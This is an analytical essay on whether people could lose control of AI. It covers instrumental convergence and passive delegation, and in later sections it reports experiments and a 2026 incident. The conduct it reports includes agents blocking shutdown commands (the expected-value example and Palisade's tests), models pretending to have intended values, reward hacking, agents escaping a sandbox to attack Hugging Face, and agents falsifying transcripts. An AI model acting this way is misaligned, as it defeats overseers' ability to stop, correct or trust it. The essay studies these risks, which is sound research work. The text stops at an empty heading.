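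The argument from conflict needs a reason for the system to resist correction. *Instrumental convergence* is the claim that agents with very different final goals will share several intermediate ones. These include avoiding shutdown, as in the argument Gates put to researchers, as well as keeping their present goals and acquiring resources. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace, who runs the research project AI Impacts, explains part of the reasoning before criticising it. Grace imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Their wishes look compatible, since everything could be a red cube, but either project might fail for lack of energy, so the two are probably rivals for it.

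A hypothetical example shows why a system might resist correction. An agent scores 10 points if it finishes its task and none if it doesn't, and there is a 20% chance that its operator will stop it first. If it does nothing to prevent this, its expected score is 8. If it can give up 1 point to block the stop command with certainty, its expected score is 9. An agent that always picks the option with the higher expected score will block the command, even if it has no fear and no wish to survive.

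The calculation changes if the attempt can fail. Suppose the operator always stops the agent after a failed attempt. Trying is then worth 10*q* − 1 points, where *q* is the chance of success, and this is more than 8 only if *q* is above 90%. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* similarly argues that trying to take over the world is rational for an AI system only if the attempt has a realistic chance of success. A weak agent may therefore accept correction only because resisting would not work. If so, tests on weak agents could be misleading about what more capable ones will do.

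*Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* follows the philosopher Dmitri Gallow in distinguishing the claim that power would be useful for many different goals from the claim that superintelligent agents will actually pursue it. Designers can try to stop an agent from pursuing power even where power would be useful. In the example, a penalty of 5 points for blocking a command would reduce the value of blocking it from 9 to 4, and the agent would not block it. It is hard to write a penalty that covers every kind of interference, including talking the operator out of giving the command.

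*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) argues that some capable systems would limit their own pursuit of power. In its example, an AI system whose goal is to make paperclips could switch on a second system that specialises in accumulating power. The second system would spend everything on getting more power and return nothing, so the first would have the same trouble controlling it that people have controlling AI. If the first system were superintelligent, it would foresee this and leave the second off. The argument assumes that the paperclip system has no power itself and could get it only by activating another agent. A system that can gather resources directly doesn't face that problem.

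Different goals also need not lead to conflict. *What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do* draws on evolutionary biology and game theory to argue that powerful parties often find alternatives to fighting, and that a misaligned AGI would probably cooperate with people or avoid them. This depends on people remaining powerful enough to be worth cooperating with or avoiding, which they might not be compared with a superintelligence. An AGI that deliberately avoided people would not be under their control, even if it never harmed them.

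### Grace's counterarguments

Grace divides the usual argument for expecting catastrophe from AI into three claims: superhuman systems will probably pursue goals, those goals will probably be very bad for people, and such systems could take control of the future. She then lists gaps in the argument, though she says others may be able to fill some.

Grace begins with what it means to pursue a goal. The dangerous kind of agent is a *utility maximiser*, which always does whatever scores highest on a single measure and so has a reason to control anything that might affect the score. No physical system can fully be one, because the calculations are too hard. Real systems fall somewhere between an ordinary thermostat and a machine that would keep a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit by upgrading the house, buying research and building a mining empire. She thinks a household robot could tidy up reliably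 by following many rules of the form "if X, then Y", and nothing in those rules would lead it to look for new ways to make the house tidy.

She also doubts that customers will want utility maximisers. Employers often prefer staff who predictably follow the rules to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways, and buyers have a reason to avoid maximisers if they are hard to use safely. Some theorists expect inconsistent systems to make themselves more consistent, and so more like maximisers, because inconsistency makes them worse at achieving their goals. Grace replies that a system with muddled preferences may repair them in a muddled way and end up no better. She considers the strength of such pressures, and how much goal-directedness would be dangerous, to be empirical questions.

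This weakens the claim that a superintelligence would pursue its goals wherever they led. It is less reassuring about ordinary correction, because an agent can block a stop command without being anything like a maximiser. The push to sell agents has also moved the market away from one future she described, in which most demand is for systems that turn inputs into outputs without pursuing goals.

Grace's other main objection is to the claim that the system's goals will be bad. She argues that people's values differ, so a system whose values fell within the human range would be no worse, in expectation, than leaving the future to other people. The claim that human values are "fragile" rests on examples in which something important is missing, such as a future without boredom that repeats one perfect moment forever. Grace answers that a face without a nose would also look badly wrong, yet AI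 systems that learn faces from examples almost never leave out the nose. They make small errors, and she thinks a system that learned human values from examples might do the same.

She names one important exception, which is that training might accidentally produce a system that understands its situation and pretends to have the intended values until it is free to act on its own. Its real values could be almost anything. Developers could not rule this out by watching the system in training, because it would behave the same way as one that had the values they wanted. If Grace is right about everything else, conflict between people and AI will be rarer and milder than Aguirre expects, but AI will still act without people supervising it, as the company does while its chief executive sleeps.

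### The limits of present systems

Others worry less because most agents today run on language models. An agent can rewrite some of the software around its model, but a substantially better model usually needs a new training run, which takes weeks or months and a lot of computing power. Developers would probably notice such a run and could test the new model before using it. Some also expect these agents to level off at about the ability of a clever human, which would be too low to invent what a takeover might require. They add that very intelligent people have not taken over the world, and that beyond a certain point extra intelligence may help a chief executive less than it helps a mathematician.

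The expected ceiling on capability is the weakest part of this case, because it assumes that later models will have the same limits as earlier ones. Even people who rely on it often concede that it would not apply to a new kind of AI. The comparison with intelligent people leaves out that no person can run a thousand copies of himself. The point about training time is stronger, but training time only limits how quickly an agent could improve its own model. An agent that already takes 1,000 actions a minute is too fast for its reviewer even if it never improves.

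Aguirre (2023), in *Keep the Future Human*, describes existing systems as highly capable but narrow, general but in need of constant human oversight, or autonomous but limited in scope. He is concerned about a system that combines capability, generality and autonomy at or above the level of the best humans. The limits of present systems are therefore evidence about how much time people have before such a system exists, but they don't show that people could control it.

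### Weaker parties who direct stronger ones

Shareholders usually know far less about a large company than its managers do. They meet about once a year and could not review even a thousandth of the managers' decisions. But they care mainly about a few results, such as profit and debt. They receive accounts that outside auditors have checked, and they can vote out the board. Economists call this a *principal-agent problem*, in which one party relies on another who knows more and may have different interests. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* describes controlling a superintelligence in the same terms.

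The arrangement can fail badly. The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after its managers had hidden large debts and its auditor had approved the accounts. Its shareholders could vote throughout, but they lacked accurate information, much like Wiener's patient, whose muscles worked but who could not sense where his limbs were.

Where shareholders do control managers, they have allies who are about as capable as the managers, including auditors, judges and rival managers who would like the job. Wiener described a case without such allies. He supposed that in ancient times a clever Greek slave must often have dominated a less intelligent Roman owner, although the law was on the owner's side. People facing a superintelligence might also have no ally of comparable ability, unless that ally was another AI system. But they can copy an AI system, test it in a thousand invented crises before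 giving it any responsibility, and alter it without its consent, and shareholders can do none of these things to a manager.

The newsletter Understanding AI expects people to keep making strategic decisions and leave tactical ones to machines, as passengers already leave second-by-second driving to Waymo's cars. Generals would still choose where on the battlefield to fly and what kinds of target to attack. It also says that people often give better feedback on a concrete proposal. For example, a chief executive who sees the blueprint for a new factory may realise that she forgot to ask for something. One reader objected that this assumes a limit on AI, since a capable enough system could also outdo people at strategy.

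The objection shows only that people's decisions might be worse than the machine's, not that people would lose the power to decide. The blueprint example is a better test of control. The chief executive can correct the blueprint because she understands it and nobody has started building. She would have no real control over a design she couldn't understand, or one a machine was already building when she first saw it.

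*Precedents for the Unprecedented* draws the opposite lesson from history, arguing that a smarter and better-organised newcomer usually rebuilds its surroundings to suit itself and that the original inhabitants can't undo the result. But conquerors arrive with their own aims and resources, whereas an AI system starts out on its owner's computers, with whatever access the owner gives it. The precedents become more relevant if an AI system can acquire resources independently, or if people give it so many that the difference no longer matters.

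### Which premises carry the argument

People could control a system much too fast for them, as they already control engines, if they could rely on other machines to follow what it was doing and stop it when necessary. The argument that people could not control even a perfectly aligned superintelligence therefore depends on both the gap in speed and ability and the premise that nothing else could oversee the system on their behalf. The best reason to accept this premise is that an overseer capable enough to follow a superintelligence would itself need overseeing.

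A possible answer is a chain of AI systems, each a little more capable than the last, in which people check the weakest and each system checks the next. A longer chain would be less reliable. If each of ten checks worked 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would work only about 60% of the time. Nobody can yet test such a chain on a superintelligence, so both the argument's premise and this answer to it remain unproven.

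If one side were far more capable, it would plausibly win a long conflict, but it is much less certain that there would be a conflict. Grace gives good reasons to think that capable systems need not be maximisers or have values far from human ones. Still, developers can't safely assume that there will be no conflict as long as a system that was pretending could pass the same tests as one that wasn't.

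Owners could reduce both problems by running a system slowly, giving it access to very little, or making it wait while the people in charge are asleep. Each of these remedies adds expense or delay, and Aguirre predicts that companies and states won't accept either because they are competing. Much of his case therefore depends on a forecast about what people will choose, and that forecast could come true even if no AI system resists human control.

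## How control can be handed over without being taken

In a passive loss of control, people hand over decisions until they can no longer judge or reverse them. Suppose an insurance company pays or refuses 1,000 claims a week. Each of its 25 assessors decides 40, at $30 a claim, and gets 5% wrong. The company then buys a program that decides a claim for $1 and gets 3% wrong. The company can lose control in this way even though the program has no aims of its own and would stop as soon as anyone told it to.

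At first the directors let the program decide each claim, and they ask the assessors to check every decision. If the program and the assessors make mistakes independently, they will disagree about 77 claims a week, and the program will be right about 48 or 49 of those. An assessor who learns that she is usually wrong when she overrules the program has a good reason to stop overruling it, and before long she may stop reading the files.

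But her disagreements were also a way to detect faults in the program. If a faulty update raised its error rate to 20%, assessors who still made up their own minds would disagree with it about 230 times a week instead of 77, but assessors who approve everything wouldn't notice any change.

The directors see that the checks rarely change a decision, so they keep five assessors and lay off 20. Staff who join later have never decided a claim. A rival that still pays 25 assessors to check every claim spends about $1.2 million more a year on the same number of claims, and has to charge higher premiums until it drops the checks or loses its customers. If the directors later want people to decide claims again, they must hire and train 20 assessors. If that takes two years, the program will decide another 100,000 claims in the meantime.

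Everyone in this story acted sensibly, and the program never resisted anyone. The directors still tell it each year how generous to be, so it is still human-directed. But they can't easily find out whether it does what they ask, and if it doesn't, they can't quickly return to their earlier arrangement.

### The argument from inferiority

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority*, which Katja Grace wrote with Nathan Young and Josh Hart in 2024, extends this pattern to human decisions in general. It has five premises:

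1. AI systems will become much more competent than people at making decisions.
2. People will therefore hand most decisions to AI systems wherever competence matters.
3. AI systems will often be able to make decisions that nobody meant to give them, because they will be good at manipulating situations.
4. If AI systems make most decisions, people will lose control of the future.
5. If people don't control the future, it will be bad by human standards.

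The first premise is a forecast, and the argument may hold even if only part of it comes true. AI Impacts notes that being cheaper or faster might have the same effect as having better judgment. The insurer's program made only slightly fewer mistakes than the staff, but it cost a thirtieth as much.

The second premise is too strong, because competence alone doesn't settle who decides. A country can reserve criminal sentencing for judges even if a program would be more consistent, and few Americans in the Rutgers survey wanted AI to decide matters such as parole without supervision. Rules like these are easiest to keep where nobody is competing, as in the courts. An insurer that reserves decisions for people can lose customers to a cheaper insurer that uses AI.

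The argument works without its third premise, which describes an active loss of control where AI systems take over decisions that people wanted to keep.

Most of the doubt concerns the fourth premise. The main objection, which AI Impacts itself raises, is that people don't generally seem to lose power by owning software that far outperforms them, even when it makes many "decisions" for them. The number of decisions is a poor measure of control. A spam filter may sort more messages in a day than its owner reads in a month, but she has lost very little control because she can check the spam folder and replace the filter in an afternoon.

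An analogy from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, which AI Impacts quotes, suggests when the premise would hold. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company, has no adult allies, and needs to hire somebody to run it. Even if he has every formal power, including the power to dismiss the manager, he can't tell an honest candidate from a dishonest one who interviews well, and he won't know when to use his power. Unlike the owner of the spam filter, the child can't judge the work he has delegated, and this difference matters much more than how many decisions each of them has handed over.

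The last premise is about values, and it needs its own defence because a future that people did not control might still go well for them.

### Institutions that no longer need people

Customers or regulators could in principle force the insurer to hire assessors again. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and co-authors, considers what would happen if customers and regulators were losing their influence too. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need people to function. AI that replaces human work would remove that reason, even if no AI system ever tried to seize power.

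Firms pay wages because they need workers, and the workers' spending shapes what firms produce. If AI does most of the work, wages become a smaller share of income, and production follows the wishes of whoever receives the rest. That could be a few owners, or AI-run firms that mostly trade with each other.

Culture has so far depended on people to write songs, news and political arguments and to decide which ones to pass on. This has limited how far ideas could drift from human needs. AI systems can now produce such material, choose who sees it and keep people company. Ideas might spread because they hold attention or suit AI systems, whether or not they benefit people.

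A state needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can all refuse to cooperate. A government that collects its revenue from AI companies and has automated its offices and police has less reason to fear a strike or a protest. Elections could continue, but the government would depend less on the people who vote in them.

Kulveit and his co-authors think the three declines would reinforce one another. People usually correct a harmful economy through politics, and bad politics through public argument. But wealthy AI companies could influence the state, and AI systems could shape the argument. The optimistic reply that voters will tax the machines and share out the money is weakest here, because it assumes that votes will keep their force after people have lost every other kind of influence.

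Countries that live on oil revenue offer a rough comparison, and their record is mixed. Many of their governments tax citizens lightly and ignore them. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and it put much of the revenue into a public fund. Its example suggests that a state can keep serving people it no longer needs for money if the institutions are in place first. Norway still needed its citizens as workers, officials and soldiers, though, so it is only a partial test of the argument.

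### What the records of use show

Nobody has measured passive loss of control across a whole society. Good data exist on one step, approval without checking, but nearly all of them concern programmers who use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. At the time, Claude Code asked users by default to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and those with 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

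Anthropic concludes that experienced users have changed how they supervise and now step in when something looks wrong. The reasons for interrupting fit this fairly well. In 32% of interruptions, people supplied missing technical context or a correction, while only 5% changed the requirements. So people were mostly correcting how the agent pursued a goal they had already set, which is control. The median turn also lasted only about 45 seconds, so an error usually had little time to grow. The figures don't measure how many errors users missed.

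People supervise AI agents less on harder tasks. Among actions that agents took through Anthropic's API, 87% of those on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% of those on highly complex ones. In a sample of nearly a million actions, 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible. Claude itself made these classifications, and Anthropic could not see whether a customer's staff reviewed the work later.

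Involvement also doesn't guarantee attention. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of Claude's requests for permission to act but rejected 39% of the plans it presented. Most requests were probably harmless, so the high approval rate needn't mean users were careless. To test whether people were paying attention, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers and replace one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

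An automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers refused only six of the 116 it missed. Anthropic later made this check the default for many users, replacing human approval. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the person.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to care than a programmer whose files were at risk. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) agrees that constant requests tire people out and that the automatic check is an improvement, but he notes that it still let 11% of the commands through. He also wants independent confirmation of the company's other claims about its security. Even so, it seems clear that the old arrangement gave users much less control than the frequent requests suggested. The new one probably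 makes them safer. It also gives Anthropic more control over individual actions, because Anthropic decides what the check blocks.

The high rejection rate for plans suggests that people still exercise judgment before the work begins. In a separate study from June 2026, Anthropic found a clear division of labour: "People decide what to build, and the agent decides how to build it." This is close to a definition of human direction. But deciding how to build something often involves choices that affect the result, and a user who has approved the plan may not notice that the agent made them.

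Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) reports an experiment on such choices, in which 50 professional analysts worked with Claude Code. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, the analysts had to advise on whether to expand a fictional farm advice programme. Along the way they made four decisions about method, each between two reasonable options. The researchers had secretly told each agent to favour a randomly chosen option in each decision, and had forbidden it to misrepresent the data.

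The analysts chose the favoured option 86% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Those who had already stated a preference changed it in 60% of cases when the agent argued for the other option, and in 6% when it agreed with them. Afterwards, 77% justified at least one choice with an argument the agent had given them, and 15% mentioned where it came from.

TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* points out that following a good argument is not the same as giving up one's judgment. All the options were defensible, and the researchers had set the agents to push for one. The effect on the final recommendation was also much weaker. When the agent favoured the method that made expansion look better, 54% of analysts recommended expanding, against 36% when it favoured the other. The experiment therefore shows that an agent's arbitrary preference can settle many small choices in work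 that people think they are directing, not that experts accept bad advice. Since many analysts may use the same few models, the same preference could influence a great deal of research without anyone having chosen it.

TecnoAndroid also describes a study by Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro in which the AI's advice was deliberately wrong. The 3,132 participants answered difficult questions and could always say they didn't know. They chose that option far less often when they saw the AI's suggestions. Their accuracy fell to about a third of what it was without AI, and their confidence nearly doubled.

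There is less evidence about the loss of skills. In a randomised trial by Anthropic, 52 mostly junior software engineers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those with AI help scored 50% on a test of what they had just used, compared with 67% for those without it, according to PPC Land's *AI coding tools could be stealing tomorrow's expertise while boosting today's productivity*. InfoQ's *Anthropic Study* (2026) reports that engineers who asked the AI about concepts scored 65% or more, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. The engineers chose how to use the AI, so part of that gap may reflect differences between the engineers themselves. The trial also measured what people learned in a short exercise, whereas the insurer's problem develops over years.

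Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in 2025, and HotNews.ro's *O companie evaluată la 350 de miliarde de dolari* reports that some feared losing the deeper skills they need to write and check code. Most of these employees work on or near the systems that could replace their judgment, so they are well placed to notice the change, but they reported a fear, not a measured decline in skill.

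### Delegating AI research to AI

In September 2026 Anthropic reported in its R&D Automation Index that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. If the ratings are right, then within projects Claude now makes many decisions that researchers used to make.

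The index is a poor measure of control because it doesn't track how often supervisors found a mistake or whether they could have done the work themselves. "Under human supervision" could describe a researcher who rejects four plans in ten or one who approves nearly everything. But as the index rises, control depends more on the quality of that supervision, because people make fewer decisions in the work itself.

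The journalist Kelsey Piper (2026) argues in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* that the leading companies intend to have less oversight. Anthropic has written that it is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems, and OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The companies hope to run far more AI researchers than people could watch. Piper imagines a head of research who is still reading an AI-written report on the next generation of models when another arrives. In this scenario, hundreds of thousands of agents have done the work, following lines of research that no human expert understands.

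Piper's title claims more than her evidence supports. The companies have announced that people will do less of the work, and she infers that people will understand too little of it to control it. The inference is strong if supervisors get all their information from the systems they supervise, as in her example. It would be weaker if company staff or outsiders repeated some of the experiments themselves. An admission she quotes from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, supports her inference. He writes that results become harder to interpret as systems become more capable.

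OpenAI's leaders say they oppose any handover. In June 2026 OpenAI wrote that powerful systems must remain subject to human control. TechRadar's *Entirely automating everything is not the future we want* takes its title from a note by Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Pachocki. A year earlier, Altman had described how people could lose control passively. ITnews' *Керівник OpenAI Альтман заявив, що ШІ може "випадково захопити світ"* reports him saying that people follow a model's advice consciously at first and then automatically, until the model directs their actions without their noticing.

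In early November 2026, Altman posted on X that "people should not cede control of the future to superintelligence". The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* quotes him as adding that this requirement should ultimately constrain AI progress. Later that month, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, rejected even a gradual handover of control, whether accidental or intentional, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

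On 30 November the two men set out a policy in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They concede that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". This is close to Aguirre's claim that alignment would not secure control. They propose limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. These limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Developers would also have to demonstrate enough safeguards before passing each capability threshold. OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

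OpenAI favours using perplexity, alongside other tests, to set the thresholds. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) explains that perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. This is a measure of capability, and a limit on capability wouldn't have helped the insurer, whose program was only slightly more accurate than the staff it replaced. OpenAI also wants the criteria for passing the first threshold to focus on whether people can still monitor the models, which is closer to the problem.

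In *Human control over AI is more than an engineering problem*, Andrew O'Shei (2026) accuses Altman of inconsistency. OpenAI encourages people to use its products as much as possible, and O'Shei expects programmers who refuse AI tools to lose out to colleagues who use them and eventually be fired. He concludes that the machines already decide what gets rewarded. This is an exaggeration, because employers make that decision and could decide otherwise. But competition can leave an individual employer or programmer with little choice, as it does with the insurer's rival. A company that is serious about human control has to be willing to lose business for it. OpenAI says that pausing training in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage. This is some evidence that it is willing, though the pause followed security failures and was not a response to gradual dependence.

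### Passengers who can change airlines

Delegation does not by itself amount to a loss of control. Airline passengers hand over every decision about a flight and can't leave once it has taken off, but people have not lost control of air travel. Travellers can choose another airline or take a train, investigators can find out why an aircraft crashed, and authorities can ground a whole type of aircraft, as they did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. Delegation leads to a loss of control when people can no longer tell whether an arrangement is working, or when they could not bear the consequences of leaving it.

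Airline passengers rely on pilots, engineers and investigators who still understand flying. If every airline used the same autopilot and nobody trained human pilots, a traveller could switch airlines but the same autopilot would still fly the plane. Customers choosing among ten insurers are in the same position if all ten use the same program.

In *ASI existential risk*, Michael Nielsen (2025) doubts that people could simply turn off a superintelligence. He says that even Facebook and X would be hard to turn off if they were bad for society, because many people depend on them and powerful interests want to keep them. He also recalls Dead Hand, a Soviet system designed to launch a nuclear counterattack automatically if the country's leaders had been killed. The leaders could have dismantled it before an attack, but nobody could have recalled its missiles after launch. Whether a decision is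 safe to delegate therefore depends partly on how much harm can happen before people take the decision back.

The insurer could have kept a way to notice faults in the program cheaply. Having one assessor independently decide 40 of the 1,000 claims each week would cost about $60,000 a year, a twenty-fifth of the cost of checking them all. She would normally disagree with the program on about 3 of the 40. After the faulty update she would disagree on about 9, so the company would probably notice within a week or two. She would need to record her verdict before seeing the program's, because many of the analysts in Anthropic's experiment gave up their stated view once the agent argued against it.

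But one assessor can't take over the other 960 claims. The company also needs some way to reverse the update, buy a different program or bring back trained staff. Keeping these options available costs money even when everything is going well, which is when directors look for savings. A regulator could require every insurer to pay, so careful insurers would no longer be at a disadvantage. On this view, passive loss is a predictable result of certain incentives, which people can change while they still have the staff and authority to do it.

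*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can decide how much autonomy to give an agent separately from how capable it is. A very capable agent can still wait for approval at the few points where a person's judgment is worth having. The rejection rate for plans suggests that people make better use of a few such approval points than of a long series of requests.

### Whether people should want control

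Sven Nyholm questions the common assumption that more control is always better. He says that self-control is generally a virtue, but that complete control over another person is wrong. He finds the wish to control a robot completely more troubling the more the robot resembles a human being, at least because of what the wish symbolises. If an AI system is more like an extension of its user, controlling it might count as self-control and be good for that reason.

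Vacek replies to Nyholm that considerable control over AI would be enough, so people don't need complete control. Vacek also argues that considerable control over another human being isn't always wrong, particularly where one person acts on another's behalf or answers for what the other does. For example, an employer who has to pay for the damage her driver causes may reasonably tell him to stop driving.

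Vacek's reply seems sufficient for most present systems. Hardly anyone would think it degrading for an insurer to want to correct its claims program. Nyholm's worry is stronger for machines built to look and behave like people, and it would be much more than symbolic if some AI systems turned out to have interests of their own. Even then, the power to stop a system that is harming others would be easier to justify than the power to make it do whatever its controllers want.

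Nielsen raises a different objection, writing that "It is not control that fundamentally matters: it's the power conferred". In his main example, a member of a doomsday cult asks a superintelligence to design a virus that spreads like measles and kills like Ebola. If the superintelligence obeys, it is fully under human control, and the result may be a catastrophe. Developers can train their models to refuse, but Nielsen cites work in which the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues retrained an openly available model to be far more helpful with dangerous viruses, spending only a few hundred dollars.

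Nielsen also argues that research on alignment and control may do more harm than good, because it makes powerful AI easier to sell and so brings dangerous capabilities sooner. Whether it does depends on how much the research speeds up development and how much it reduces other risks, and he measures neither. His central point, that a system one person controls completely may be beyond the control of everybody it harms, doesn't depend on this argument. OpenAI describes the same difficulty when it says that the balance of power would be wrong in a world where any individual can easily harm millions, and also in one where a single company dominates.

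Some people who worry about the long-term future work on properties of AI other than obedience. If people stay in control, much will depend on how wisely they use it, and they have used power badly before, as in factory farming. AI systems that reason carefully about ethical questions, and leave certain questions to people, might help them choose better. If people lose control, the systems' goals will matter a great deal. A system that avoids gambles, or has modest goals that many outcomes would satisfy, would have less reason to fight anyone than one that seeks every available resource for a single purpose.

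Researchers know little about how to train for such properties or whether they would last as systems became more capable. The properties are also a poor reason to give up control early, because anyone who discovers that a system has acquired the wrong preferences needs control over it to change them.

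## What AI agents have done outside their instructions

Until 2026, most of the evidence that AI agents might escape human control came from experiments that researchers had designed to look for it. In October 2026, Uuk and colleagues published a structured assessment of that evidence. They judged how well each of 19 studies supported the claim that AI systems have one of eight properties that would help a system escape control. They made 25 judgments because some studies dealt with several properties.

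| Property | Meaning | Findings for | Findings against | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Planning and acting without step-by-step instructions | 3 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Making copies of itself and keeping them running | 1 | 1 | Speculative |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Pursuing an unintended goal that happened to bring good results in training | 1 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
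| Persuasion | Changing people's minds | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | Scoring well without doing the task as intended | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Resisting shutdown | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | Knowing what it is and what situation it is in | 3 | 3 | Weakly implausible |
| Strategic deception | Misleading people in order to achieve something | 6 | 1 | Weakly plausible |

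Three authors independently marked each study for construct validity (whether the experiment measures the property it claims to measure), content validity (whether it covers the whole property) and external validity (whether the result would hold outside the experiment). They settled disagreements by majority vote. A study with even one mark of "insufficient" counted as speculative. A study with mostly cautionary marks counted as weak evidence for or against the property, depending on its result.

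Taking the eight properties together, Uuk and colleagues call loss of control "weakly plausible". They mean that there are signs of the danger, but the experiments behind those signs have serious weaknesses. The phrase describes the strength of the evidence and gives no probability, so it does not mean "rather unlikely".

No study earned the best mark for external validity, and Uuk and colleagues suspect that no study of the most dangerous properties can. To show that a system could copy itself across the internet and survive there, researchers would have to let it try. The grade could therefore stay low even if the danger grew, although being unsafe to test doesn't make a claim better supported.

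The verdicts also depend on how strictly one marks. Six of the eight properties would be rated speculative under stricter marking, while agency and strategic deception would be rated highly plausible under a more generous standard. Uuk and colleagues chose studies partly for their influence, which favours striking results.

The assessment covers models available up to mid-2025, at least a year before the incidents described below. It leaves out passive loss of control, so it doesn't apply to cases like the insurer that stopped checking its claims program. It deals mainly with what systems can do, and much less with what they tend to do.

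In one of the 19 studies, a small-scale precursor to the events of 2026, Denison and colleagues trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat at. Some of the models then rewrote the program that scored them, although nobody had trained them to. This happened in fewer than one in a hundred trials, but further training against cheating did not eliminate it.

### A shutdown experiment

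Both studies of self-preservation relied on artificial crises. In one, Lynch and colleagues tested 16 leading models in a scenario where a harmful act was the only way for a model to keep pursuing its goal. A model that chose the act may therefore have been solving the problem it was given rather than trying to survive. Some models justified the act by its value to the organisation they were working for.

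The non-profit group Palisade Research ran a simpler experiment in 2025. It gave models a series of easy maths problems and told them that a message might announce a shutdown, in which case they should allow it. When the message came partway through, a model could either let the computer shut down with problems unsolved or tamper with the shutdown program and carry on. OpenAI's o3 prevented the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs, its codex-mini in 12 and its o4-mini in 1. The models from Anthropic, Google and xAI complied every time.

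The instructions were ambiguous because they required the model both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, without specifying which took priority. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind repeated the experiment with an added statement that the shutdown took priority, and the resistance disappeared. Palisade later reported that some newer models interfered even when explicitly instructed not to, and that the wording greatly affected how often they did so.

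This is a good objection to the claim that the models were trying to stay alive. It is less reassuring about control, because people's instructions are often ambiguous and an operator expects a stop button to work however the task was worded. However, the experimenters had left the shutdown program where the model could alter it, which a careful operator would not do.

### The attack on Hugging Face

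The attack of July 2026 took place on a real company's computers, and no researcher had designed it. It began with ExploitGym, a test OpenAI was running in which an agent has to find and use a flaw in a given program and bring back a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. To find out what its models could do, OpenAI ran them without some of the safeguards in its public products. Most of the agents that mattered to the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

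OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that many of the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. Figures in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) fit this explanation. The company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the attack.

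The agents found a way to leave messages for each other on a service inside OpenAI, and then a way to reach the internet. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, where they ran their own code on 41 servers and copied some private data and code.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags. But they had read a paper about the test and concluded that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the flags. They went to Hugging Face largely to find out how the scoring worked, rather than to get the answers. OpenAI's version of the program did not check how the flags were obtained, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

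This bears on the weakest verdict in Uuk and colleagues' assessment, which concerns situational awareness. The agents knew they were in a test and reasoned at length about who or what would mark it, but they were wrong about a central fact. A system may be able to act on its beliefs about its situation in ways nobody wants, even when those beliefs are inaccurate.

### What the agents made of their instructions

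METR read the agents' written reasoning and found that they recognised the attack as outside their task. Of 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined in. Some refused. One left after writing that the activity was clearly unethical, and others tried to stop the transfer of private data.

OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated because it correctly understood that its instructions did not cover a real company's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as permission and continued, although no person had given permission.

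The agents also took on work from one another. One handed out several hundred assignments and at times recruited other agents for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks. In OpenAI's account, an agent noted that its task had been a security exercise and that "we've diverged". OpenAI also describes dangerous actions "that no human directed".

That wording makes the term "human-directed" harder to apply. People set the original task for each of these agents, but an agent that has put its task aside to run errands for other agents is pursuing an aim that no person chose. Direction can also lapse during a run, and if nobody is watching, the person who gave the instruction will keep assuming that the agent is following it.

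Some agents tried to falsify the record of their own actions. METR examined about 1,300 transcripts and found false entries in at least 96, or about 7%. All were small trials, and the agents' reasoning concerned the scoring program, not human supervisors. But people rely on the same transcripts to see what an agent has done, which is the first step of the control loop, so false entries meant for the scoring program could also mislead them.

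### When people noticed

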